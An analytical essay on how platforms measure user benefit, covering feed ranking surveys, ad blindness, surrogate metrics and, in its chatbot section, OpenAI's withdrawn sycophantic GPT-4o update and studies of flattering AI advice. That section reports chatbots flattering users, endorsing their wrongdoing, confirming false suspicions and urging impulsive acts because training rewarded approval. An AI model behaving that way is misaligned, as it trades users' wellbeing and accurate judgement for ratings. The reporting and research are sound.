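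In 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that survey-based ranking improves retention. The two studies from Meta now provide some, at least over short periods. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) also reports that a short-video platform raised satisfaction and watch time in a seven-day test. These results probably overstate the benefits of survey-based ranking, because companies have more reason to publish the changes they kept than the ones they dropped for reducing engagement.

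Surveys about a platform as a whole are much harder to shift than ratings of single posts. Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions" raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being, which Mark Zuckerberg had said the change would improve. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Even giving up Facebook for six weeks improved emotional well-being by only about 0.06 standard deviations. More specific questions can detect effects that broad ones miss. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, 2% fewer people reported comparing themselves unfavourably with others, although general well-being didn't change.

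### "Good for the world"

In 2020 Facebook asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, report that users were more likely to call a post "bad for the world" if many people had seen it. Staff trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and moved those posts down in the feed.

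The first version made objectionable posts less visible, but people also opened Facebook less often. An internal summary said the results were good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The team then tried a weaker version that covered more posts but moved each one down less. Facebook approved this version, which left more objectionable material in people's feeds but didn't reduce sessions or time spent.

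Sessions therefore worked as a guardrail metric. At Bing, tracking sessions per user helped protect searchers from changes that made results worse. At Facebook, a fall in sessions led the company to block a change that users' answers seemed to support. The fall might mean that people found the cleaner feed less useful, or that they had fewer reasons to open the app out of habit or anger. Users' answers didn't settle this because the question was about the world rather than about them, and someone can think a celebrity scandal is bad for the world and still want to read about it.

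The published account doesn't give the size of the fall, so we can't judge how much Facebook gave up by choosing the weaker version. A company spokesman said that Facebook never made a change to the News Feed solely because of its effect on time spent.

### Sliders for values

A platform can also let users set the ranking themselves instead of predicting their answers. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built such a system for X, using the 19 basic values that Epstein and colleagues had measured. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on every value, and the user gives each value a weight from −1 to 1. Suppose someone sets "caring" to 1 and "wealth" to −0.5, and leaves the other weights at 0. A post that scores 4 for caring and 2 for wealth gets 4 − 1 = 3 points, while one that scores 0 for caring and 5 for wealth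 gets −2.5.

The researchers tested whether people could recognise the result. In the first experiment, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about their values, then saw two unlabelled versions of their own feed, one in X's order and the other ranked by a value they held strongly. They identified the value-ranked feed in 76% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. If people guessed whenever they couldn't tell, they recognised the feed about half the time. They identified it in 90% of trials when the value was "caring", but in 62% when it was freedom to determine one's own actions.

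In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Those who changed one slider later recognised their feed in 73% of trials, compared with 62% for those who changed several. By the same reasoning, the second group really recognised their feed only about a quarter of the time. More sliders let people describe what they want more precisely, but make it harder for them to tell whether the feed matches what they asked for.

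Among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the settings mostly matched the values they had reported in the questionnaire. The order of their new feeds was almost unrelated to X's. But people can recognise a feed without preferring it. Each person also used the system in only one session, so the experiments don't show whether anyone would keep their settings, or would still use the feed a month later.

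### Settings that few people change

Most platforms at the 2024 workshop said that only a few per cent of users used any ranking control other than following accounts. One platform had increased use of its controls up to tenfold by making them easier to find or prompting people to use them, so low use doesn't prove that people are content with their feeds.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an example from internal Meta documents. When people had to turn on a setting to hide the number of likes, 0.72% did so. When Meta hid the numbers by default, 35% left them hidden. If the two groups were similar, about 65% of people cared enough to bring the numbers back, fewer than 1% cared enough to hide them, and roughly a third accepted whatever Meta had chosen, so neither figure shows what that third preferred.

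Controls can still be informative when few people use them, and can improve the feeds of people who never do. Meta found that some users like a post and then ask to see less of the same kind, which a ranking based on likes would miss. In 2022 Facebook predicted what people would dislike from signals such as other users' clicks on the X that hides a post. Cunningham and colleagues report that adding this prediction to the ranking raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3% and cut inflammatory viral content by 8–10%. But some users report or hide posts to harm accounts they oppose, so some platforms limit how much these signals count.

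## What happened when chatbots were chosen by ratings and return visits?

OpenAI collects both stated and revealed preferences about its chatbot, ChatGPT. Users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer, and the company sometimes shows them two answers and asks which is better. It also records how often users return. In April 2025 an update did well on both kinds of measure, but it was so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

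### The version called HH

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose it, using New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidate versions and kept a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then A/B tested these on some of its users. Staff came to call the standout version HH. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

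HH also went through what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a new model and judge how it behaves. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong the conversation and praise the user. Three employees said the team set up a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives a milder account, in which some testers found the behaviour slightly off but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

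The accounts agree that OpenAI decided to release HH after weighing good test scores and apparently happy users against the impressions of a few testers. It finished the release on Friday 25 April.

Users complained immediately. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI found that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

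The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, so they don't prove that most people disliked HH. Neither account reports that ratings or return visits fell after the release. OpenAI withdrew the update because it judged the behaviour bad, and the average user may have still liked it.

OpenAI restored a version called GG, which dated from late March and was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, admitted that "the last couple of" updates had that fault. But GG was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains. In August, it introduced GPT-5, a less validating model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. A collection of cases can't show how often this happened, or how many of these people would have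 had a crisis anyway.

An A/B test that tracks averages would miss harm on this scale. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 people. If a new version increased that share by half, a test would need about 90,000 users per version to detect the change, by the rule of thumb for sample sizes, and someone would have to check their conversations for those signs. In spring 2025 OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of distress. If the affected people came back more often, they would have raised HH's score.

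### Training and selection

Users' approval influenced the model in two ways, during training and again when OpenAI chose which version to release.

In the part of training called reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt and receives a score for each one. Training then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, safe and helpful. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It concluded that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

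OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. A simple example shows how they could still do harm together. Suppose someone asks about a bad business idea, and the score for each answer is

score = M + w × T

where M is the main reward, T is the predicted chance of a thumbs-up, and w is the weight on users' approval. A frank answer has M = 0.8 and T = 0.5, while a flattering one has M = 0.6 and T = 0.9. The frank answer scores higher as long as w is below 0.5. Now suppose that three changes to the training each have the same effect as raising w by 0.2. With any one of them, the frank answer wins by 0.90 to 0.78. With all three, w is 0.6 and the flattering answer wins by 1.14 to 1.10.

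GPT-4o had already learned from users' choices before April. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) describes this as part of a wider push for popularity. According to excerpts from the Wall Street Journal article quoted by ziyunli, ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on which ones they preferred. Some staff warned that relying too heavily on these signals could make the model unsafe.

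These pairs provide the direct comparison that a standard A/B test lacks, but they weren't enough to prevent sycophancy. Early versions of GPT-4o with a lot of this training did little better on internal tests of science and reasoning. Yet people inside OpenAI credited the model with large jumps in daily users, according to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*. This popularity wasn't evidence that the model had become much better at science, though users may have gained something that those tests don't measure, such as clearer explanations or a friendlier tone.

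The A/B test measured users' approval a second time, so it was not an independent check on the training. If people reward flattery when they rate single answers, they will probably also prefer a version that has learned to flatter them. OpenAI overruled the testers, who were a more independent check.

OpenAI then changed its launch process. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to add tests for sycophancy, which its competitor Anthropic had been running since 2022. Sycophancy thus became a kind of guardrail metric, which protects against a problem OpenAI now knows about. The testers had noticed something wrong with HH without having a metric for it, so their judgement may be the more useful safeguard against the next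 unfamiliar problem, provided managers act on it.

### What flattery does to judgement

The HH episode doesn't show whether flattery harms ordinary users or only annoys them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied this question through experiments on people's quarrels (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026).

Researchers first checked how often chatbots take the user's side. They gave 11 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. Overall, the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

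Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds of messages with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. The table shows the effect of flattering replies compared with critical ones, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

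| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the answer's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Intention to ask the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People who received flattering replies became surer of themselves and less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. They also rated the replies more highly, trusted the source more and were more inclined to use it again. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones.

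One explanation is that people didn't recognise the flattery. Participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair", even when it only repeated their own view. Its replies were also less likely to mention the other person's perspective, and people can't easily notice what they haven't been told. The first experiment also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the second told some participants that a person had written it. Neither change altered the effect of flattery on people's judgement of the conflict.

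The experiments compare endorsement with disapproval and have no neutral version, so the results don't show how much of the gap comes from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them apologetic. (Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as agreement.) In the third experiment, nobody could check who had been at fault. Some participants were presumably in the right, and a chatbot that told them so did them no harm. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem because the forum had already judged them, but people had less at stake. The researchers also asked participants only just after the conversation whether they intended to return, and didn't track return visits.

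Given how much participants' answers varied in the third experiment, an A/B test would need about 170 people per version to detect the greater intention to return, and about 240 to detect the lower willingness to make up with the other person. The harm is almost as easy to detect as the approval, but only if the company asks users about it, because a thumbs-up button records only their opinion of the chatbot's answer.

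### Ratings before and after people act

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar problems in real conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, which employs two of the four researchers. They had a language model screen 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for exchanges that might "disempower" users by leading them to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. In one pattern, Claude confirmed users' suspicions that relatives or government agencies were stalking them. In another, it wrote complete romantic messages that users apparently sent unchanged.

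About 1 conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to create false beliefs. Sharma and colleagues calculate that this rate would produce about 76,000 such conversations a day out of 100 million. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer still.

To find out what users thought of these exchanges, the researchers turned to a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings with the average for all rated conversations:

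| | Moderate or severe potential for harm | Signs that the harm had happened |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

Users gave high ratings to exchanges that could lead them astray. Ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's advice, for example by sending a message it had written. But users who had adopted a false belief still gave high ratings, even when they appeared to have acted on that belief.

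The contrast arises partly from how the researchers identified harm. A conversation could count as showing a harmful action because the user wrote something like "it wasn't me" about a message they had sent, and someone who writes that is unlikely to click thumbs-up. One sign of a false belief was gratitude, such as a user telling Claude that it had opened their eyes. The ratings in the right-hand column therefore don't measure how most people feel after following bad advice. Many who regret it never return to the conversation, so the researchers couldn't count them.

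The left-hand column is better evidence, because those conversations didn't have to contain regret or gratitude. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across topics. But Anthropic notes in its summary of the research that the users who give ratings may not be typical, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer to the same question.

The researchers also tested a preference model, a program that learns to predict which answers people prefer and then scores answers during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited a disempowering reply and had Claude answer each one 32 times. Choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest made disempowering answers neither much more nor much less common. A company can therefore build a training signal that is less biased towards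 such answers than raw ratings seem to be, but this one didn't correct the problem, and the prompts were artificial.

### Why the timing of a rating matters

Clicks failed because people chose before they knew what they were getting. A thumbs-up is a stated preference, but it favoured flattery for much the same reason. Someone who has just read a plan for confronting their sister can judge whether it sounds wise and sympathetic, but doesn't yet know how she will react.

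A return visit can also come too early. Suppose someone asks for advice on Monday, returns with another question on Tuesday, confronts the sister on Wednesday and regrets it on Thursday. By then the chatbot has a thumbs-up and a next-day return, and the log may never record the quarrel. Whether the evidence is stated or revealed matters less here than whether the person had seen the consequences:

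| | Revealed preference | Stated preference |
|---|---|---|
| Before the consequences | Clicking on a headline, returning to a chatbot the next day | Giving an answer a thumbs-up |
| After the consequences | Sending back a jacket | Saying that the advice was a mistake |

OpenAI reached a similar diagnosis in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. It wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

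Waiting to ask users for a rating helps only if they find out what went wrong. In Anthropic's data, users who acted on false beliefs were still satisfied afterward. If asked again a month later, they might give another thumbs-up.

### Could A/B tests do this on their own?

OpenAI could stop training on thumbs-up clicks and still use A/B tests to decide what to release. In *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, Daniel Paleka argues that these tests alone could push chatbots towards keeping users instead of helping them. A company that ships only the updates that increase retention will select changes that bring people back, whether or not they help users. Making a model more helpful would increase retention, but it is hard. It may be easier to make the model agree with users, suggest another question after every answer, or admit less often that it doesn't know.

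Paleka compares A/B testing to evolution, in which random changes survive if they increase reproduction. But Paleka concedes that the selection pressure is weak, because each test yields only "a single bit of information", whether to ship the change. Paleka also doubts that such tests had shaped chatbots much by late 2025.

A rough calculation supports the concession. Suppose each proposed update changes retention and flattery at random, with a correlation of 0.3 between the two effects. The company measures retention perfectly and ships every update that raises it. Each proposal then adds 0.12 units of flattery on average, where one unit is the standard deviation of a single proposed update's effect on flattery. After 10 proposals, the average increase is 1.2 units, but chance typically shifts the total by about 2.2 units in either direction, so the chatbot could easily have become less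 flattering. After 100 proposals, the average increase is 12 units, and chance typically shifts the total by only about 7.

Selection therefore needs many rounds to have a reliable effect, and real tests are noisier than this. Paleka counted five announced updates to ChatGPT in October 2025. At that rate, 100 proposals would take 20 months. The coding tool Claude Code had 92 changes that month, though it isn't known how many went through an A/B test. Training on ratings is much faster, because each of the millions of daily comparisons can carry as much information as one decision to ship. For HH, training probably created most of the flattery, and the A/B test mainly failed to stop it.

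But one bit can matter a lot if it decides how a company trains its next model. According to the excerpts from Schechner and colleagues' article, GPT-4o's success with users led engineers to keep relying on user signals in later updates. A company will reuse the training methods that win its tests, and each one can change a model far more than a random update would. The calculation leaves this out, so it probably understates the long-run effect of selection.

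The argument also depends on which metrics companies use. Paleka guessed that retention and engagement were the main ones. Hill and Valentino-DeVries' reporting supports this for OpenAI, where the rate at which users came back daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025.

### Return visits as a measure of success

OpenAI defends using return visits as a measure. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) rejected time spent and clicks as measures of success. The company said it cared more about whether people had done what they came for, and that less time in the product was often a sign that it had worked. But it also tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because this showed that ChatGPT was "useful enough to come back to".

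The argument has some force because, as with search engines, people can take their questions to a competitor. But the employees' account of HH is a counterexample. Users came back to it more often, and within days of releasing it OpenAI decided it was worse. Return visits can show that people get something from a chatbot, but not whether they get good advice or reassurance.

Frequent use isn't clearly a sign of benefit either. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This correlation doesn't show that heavy use caused those outcomes, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more.

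In October 2025, two months after defending return visits, OpenAI made them a target. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one goal in an accompanying memo was to increase daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman called for "better use of user signals", according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*. Jin (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI missed an internal goal of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025.

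A target for daily users gives staff a reason to prefer whatever brings people back, including flattery, so OpenAI depended more heavily on the sycophancy tests it now had. Such a target doesn't have to produce flattery, because people might also return more often if the chatbot became faster or better at searching the web.

In February 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-4o, by then available only to paying customers. Officials said in internal meetings that they had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it each day, but many of them were devoted to it. One told reporters that it had talked him out of suicide and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, including some against the retirement. These users had known the model for months, so their approval was more considered than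 a thumbs-up. Altman said that some users loved the model and that it had caused others harm they didn't want. An average rating or retention rate can't show how to weigh one group against the other.

OpenAI has since emphasised whether users return over longer periods. In a March podcast interview, BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026), the host asked Turley to divide 100 points among the metrics that mattered most. Turley put them all on long-term retention, reasoning that people who come back after three months must be getting their problems solved. Turley also said the company looks at weekly users and many other measures, and that there is no single thing it can optimise.

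Whether users return after three months is a better measure than whether they return the next day, because three months is long enough for much bad advice to have consequences. But people can return after three months for the same mix of reasons as after one day. Some of GPT-4o's most loyal users stayed far longer than that, and both its admirers and its critics attribute that loyalty to the way it affirmed its users.

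In *A scorecard for the AI age* (July 2026), OpenAI argued that its business customers should judge AI by the work it accomplishes instead of by the number of active users. A company that uses AI to write software or process invoices can do this more easily, because it can check whether the software runs and the invoices are correct. There is no similar check for a conversation about whether to apologise to a friend.

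## Can longer tests and better proxies predict lasting benefit?

Few companies will wait six months to decide on a new page layout, even if a two-week test might mislead them. Many instead run a few long tests and use the results to work out which early measurements predict what happens later. Long tests can expose delayed harm, but they still measure behaviour, and analysts normally still assume that users in one group don't affect users in the other.

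### How searchers learn to ignore ads

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, studied what happens when Google changes the ads on its search pages. In a short test, more ads bring in more money. Linden (2022), in a blog post also called *Focus on the Long-term*, explains why the gain doesn't last. The search engine has already used its best ads, so the extra ones are worse on average. People who keep seeing poor ads look at and click on ads less, and they come back less often. Google's researchers call the drop in clicking "ads blindness" and the opposite, when good ads make people more willing to click, "sightedness".

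Suppose version A shows two ads per page and people click on each 5% of the time. Version B shows three, and people click on each 4% of the time. Per 100 pages, version A gets 10 clicks and version B gets 12, or 20% more. But if version B's users gradually become a quarter less likely to click on any ad, version B ends up with 9 clicks, 10% fewer than version A.

Over months of such a test, the gap would shrink as users learned, but it would also move with the seasons and with other changes to the ad system, and these movements can be larger than the effect of learning. Google's researchers therefore ran the A/B test for months and then showed both groups the same page, so any remaining difference had to come from what the groups had seen before. In the example, if everyone now sees version A, the control group clicks 10 times per 100 pages and version B's former users click 7.5 times.

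That comparison has to wait until the A/B test ends. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang describe a second design that measures users' learning while the test is running. Each day, a program picks a new random set of users who normally see version A and gives them version B for that day. These users see the same page as people who have had version B for weeks, but without those weeks of experience.

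The researchers followed ten changes to the number or ranking of ads. Each time, people's willingness to click moved quickly at first and then levelled off, roughly along the curve

learned effect after t days = L × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

where L is the final effect and τ, the same for all ten changes, sets the speed. With L = −25% and an invented τ of 60 days, version B would still be 14% ahead after two weeks. It would lose its lead after about 66 days.

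Each long study took about three months, so Google had few results to build a forecast from. The researchers kept their model simple and found that ad quality, meaning the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they linked to, predicted how users would respond. The model worked for a fairly wide range of changes to the ad system, but the effects of changes to the look of the page were harder to predict. The researchers used the model to build an OEC that took later clicks into account.

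One possible flaw is that Google tracked browser cookies, not people. Someone who clears their cookies looks like a new user, so the people Google could follow for months may have been unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that any resulting bias would be unlikely to correlate so closely with ad quality.

Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. The researchers say this was good for both users and the business. If so, Google had been showing mobile users far more ads than was good for its business.

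The study gives good evidence that people notice poor ads and respond to them, but not that they always want fewer ads. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads* describes a 2017 experiment on a search engine with nearly 3 million users, half of whom saw fewer prominent ads for two months. Sahni and Zhang analysed the results and found that the users who saw more ads were more satisfied with the search engine. The extra ads may have been good enough to help people find things.

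### What Google did next

In 2011 Google changed its ad auction to account for the long-term effect of showing each ad. An internal Google presentation outlines the formula. It was released in 2023 as evidence in the American government's antitrust case, *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, and the Justice Department's exhibit list dates it to June 2019.

score = bid × predicted click-through rate − blindness cost

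Suppose one advertiser bids $2 per click and its ad has a 5% chance of being clicked, so each showing earns 10 cents on average. Another bids $3 with a 4% chance, which earns 12 cents. If the blindness cost is 2 cents for the first ad and 6 cents for the second, the first is worth more, at 8 cents compared with 6.

The slides also describe a set of changes called Melting Pot, which reduced the number of ads "dramatically". Revenue per thousand searches fell sharply, then recovered after several weeks, and total revenue recovered after several months. People also learned to search about 0.4% more. A two-week test judged on revenue would have led Google to reject the package. But Google reduced the number of ads by raising the minimum an ad had to be worth, and the slides note that this also raises what advertisers pay. Higher prices may therefore explain part of the recovery in revenue.

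Google still runs tests designed to detect user learning. For its *EU 2025 Report on the Value of News Content* (2025), it kept users in the same groups for 78 days and repeated the analysis using only cookies and accounts older than the experiment.

Even two or three months can be too short. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) cites a 21-month test of audio ads on Pandora, an internet radio service, in which some effects were more than twice as large after a year as after two months. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) reports a test in which showing the most ads raised searches per user by 3.3%, while a measure of daily engagement fell by about 2% and the gap widened from day to day. Bing's ranking bug had also made people search more while giving them worse results.

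### Predicting the outcome before it happens

A surrogate is a short-term proxy metric that stands in for a long-term outcome. For example, someone's activity in their first two weeks might stand in for whether they are still a user after six months. The idea comes from medicine, where researchers may not want to wait years to learn whether a drug saves lives.

The economist Susan Athey and three co-authors proposed combining many surrogates into a single prediction, the surrogate index. Let S be a user's short-term measurements, X what the company knew about the user before the test, and Y the long-term outcome. From past data, the company estimates

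index(S, X) = the average of Y among past users with the same S and X

It then calculates the index for everyone in a new test:

estimated long-term effect = average index in version B − average index in version A

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the three assumptions behind this. The first is that the new test compares like with like, which random assignment ensures. The second, surrogacy, is that knowing which version a user had doesn't help predict Y once we know their S and X. The third, comparability, is that S and X predict Y in the same way in the new test as in the past data.

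Surrogacy can fail badly. Suppose a news app sends frequent alerts to 100 users and none to another 100. In the past, 80% of users who were active in their first two weeks stayed for six months, compared with 30% of the rest.

| | No alerts | Alerts, as predicted by the index | Alerts, what happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active in the first two weeks | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| Active users who stay | 40 (80%) | 56 (80%) | 42 (60%) |
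| Inactive users who stay | 15 (30%) | 9 (30%) | 6 (20%) |
| All users who stay | 55 | 65 | 48 |

The alerts increase activity, and in both groups active users are far more likely to stay than inactive ones, yet the alerts cause more people to leave, a pattern called the surrogate paradox.

Two things went wrong. Keen readers are both active and loyal, but an alert that gets a lukewarm reader to open the app doesn't make that reader keen. If the 20 extra active users stayed at the old inactive rate of 30%, the total would be 55, the same as without alerts. The alerts also annoyed people in a way that activity didn't capture, and seven more users left as a result. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) makes the related point that adding more short-term measures can help to capture something like annoyance but doesn't remove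 hidden causes such as keenness.

In medicine, relying on a correlated proxy has led to deaths. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that suppressed irregular heart rhythms, which were known to be associated with cardiac death. The drug gained approval on that basis, but later trials found that it increased the risk of cardiac death.

Product changes add another difficulty because they are usually permanent. A patient may take a drug for a week, but a new ranking algorithm continues to affect users long after S is measured. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026), a study with the delivery company DoorDash, lists this continued exposure as one way the surrogate assumptions can fail.

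### How well the predictions work

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, checked the method on 200 A/B tests (1,098 test arms) of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. They used 14 days of data to predict the average daily outcome over 63 days, then compared the conclusions drawn from the predictions with those drawn from the actual 63-day results.

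The verdicts agreed about 95% of the time, but a program that always answered "no clear effect" would have agreed about 79% of the time, because about 79% of the 63-day results were not statistically significant. The 95% is also slightly too high to fit the paper's other figures. The index showed no significant effect in 86.5% of cases, compared with 79% for the 63-day measurement, so the two could have agreed at most 92.5% of the time.

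Shipping decisions based on the index would have selected 65% of the versions that won at 63 days. Of the versions selected, 79% were winners at 63 days and none was significantly worse. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a company could make up for the missed winners by running about 53% more tests, and two-week tests leave room for up to four times as many.

That is a good argument for short tests when the aim is to predict the next two months. But the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average, so the index and the outcome it predicted were partly based on the same data. And Netflix's long-term outcome was a measure taken from the product, so the check can't show whether members were better off.

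Netflix has since used past tests to choose better proxies. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), Netflix researchers used 123 earlier tests to estimate how much the company's main long-term metric would have gained under different rules for what to ship. The results favoured a new proxy metric, which Netflix had computed for 257 tests by the time of the paper.

Past experiments can mislead us about which short-term metrics predict lasting benefit. Suppose a change does nothing, but by chance the group that gets it contains more keen users. That group will click more in the first week and visit more in the sixth month. Across hundreds of such tests, clicks will appear to predict visits even though none of the changes affected either. One remedy is to split each test's users in half at random, then measure clicks in one half and visits in the other, so that chance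 differences in clicks are unrelated to chance differences in visits.

*Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) treats each short-term metric as an imprecise measure of a few underlying causes. *PROXIMA* (2026) scores how reliable an existing proxy is and looks for groups of users for whom the proxy fails.

Sigerson and colleagues brought together 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most thought it rare for a change to look good in a short test and prove harmful in a long one, or the reverse. They thought published work exaggerates the problem because reversals make better stories. They also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the short-term value of the same metric.

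But they named exceptions, including changes to content quality, games that push players to spend, and some price tests. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos had lowered watch time by 0.5% after three weeks, but eventually raised it. These exceptions matter a lot here, because a company would most want to know whether users benefit when it changes content quality. The evidence that reversals are rare is also selective. Companies usually stop a test early if the results look terrible, so they have few long tests of changes that start badly.

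Goodhart's law applies to surrogates too. One expert gave the example of a team that finds that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, so it sends everyone a notification every seven days. The original pattern was real, but it came from people who returned without a reminder.

### Fewer notifications

For more than a year, Facebook filtered out notifications that weren't relevant to the user and compared the result with a control group. Sigerson and colleagues report that time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. The likely reason, as Google found with ads, is that people who get a lot of dull notifications learn to ignore them all or turn them off, and this takes time to undo.

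Instagram also changed how it chooses which notifications to send. Ranking them by predicted clicks favours people who would have opened the app anyway. Meta (2022) describes a model that instead estimates how much difference a notification would make. Instagram then sent substantially fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement. In 2025 it cut repetitive notifications, and Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) reports a higher click-through rate. That is weak evidence of improvement, since dropping the least popular notifications raises the rate almost automatically. If someone clicks on 3 of 10 notifications and the app drops five that would have drawn one click, the rate rises from 30% to 40% even though the person clicks less.

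Facebook's result is more informative because time spent rose despite the missing reminders, which is good news for a company that had feared losing engagement. But time spent would have risen whether people had come to trust the notifications more or had built up a stronger habit.

### Return visits as a sign of value

In most of this work, the final outcome is some form of retention, revenue or use. Xu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, choose return visits as their long-term outcome, while noting that researchers are still working out what a good long-term experience is. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) instead proposes serving users' considered preferences about their own future. It suggests that platforms could ask users directly or give more weight to signals that take some thought or effort.

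Return visits can be a poor measure of lasting benefit. Users came back more often to the flattering HH, and people in the self-control experiments were willing to pay for limits on apps they kept opening.

Agarwal, Usunier and two colleagues proposed in 2024, in *System-2 Recommenders*, that the timing of visits can separate value from impulse. They assume that content people find useful makes them more likely to return for a long time, while the pull of content that merely grabs them fades fast. In simplified form, each item adds

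a × e^(−t/short) + b × e^(−t/long)

to the rate at which the user visits t days later. Here a is the item's impulsive pull and b its lasting value. "Short" and "long" set how quickly each part fades.

Suppose a funny clip has a = 0.5 and b = 0, and a cooking lesson has a = 0 and b = 0.1. The effect measured by a fades over 1 day, and the effect measured by b fades over 30 days. After one day, the clip adds 0.18 visits a day and the lesson adds 0.10. After a week, the clip adds almost nothing and the lesson still adds 0.08. In total, the clip produces half an extra visit and the lesson produces three. A platform would promote the clip if it looked only at next-day returns, but the lesson if it estimated a and b.

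The method works as long as impulses fade fast. Habit breaks that assumption, because someone who has opened an app every evening for a year may keep doing so even if they get nothing out of it. The 2020 experiment on social media suggests that such habits last for at least weeks, and the model would count a lasting habit as value. Fear of missing out could have the same effect, since it doesn't fade as long as the user's friends stay on the app.

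Usefulness can also reduce return visits, since someone who has learned how to fix a tap doesn't need another video about it.

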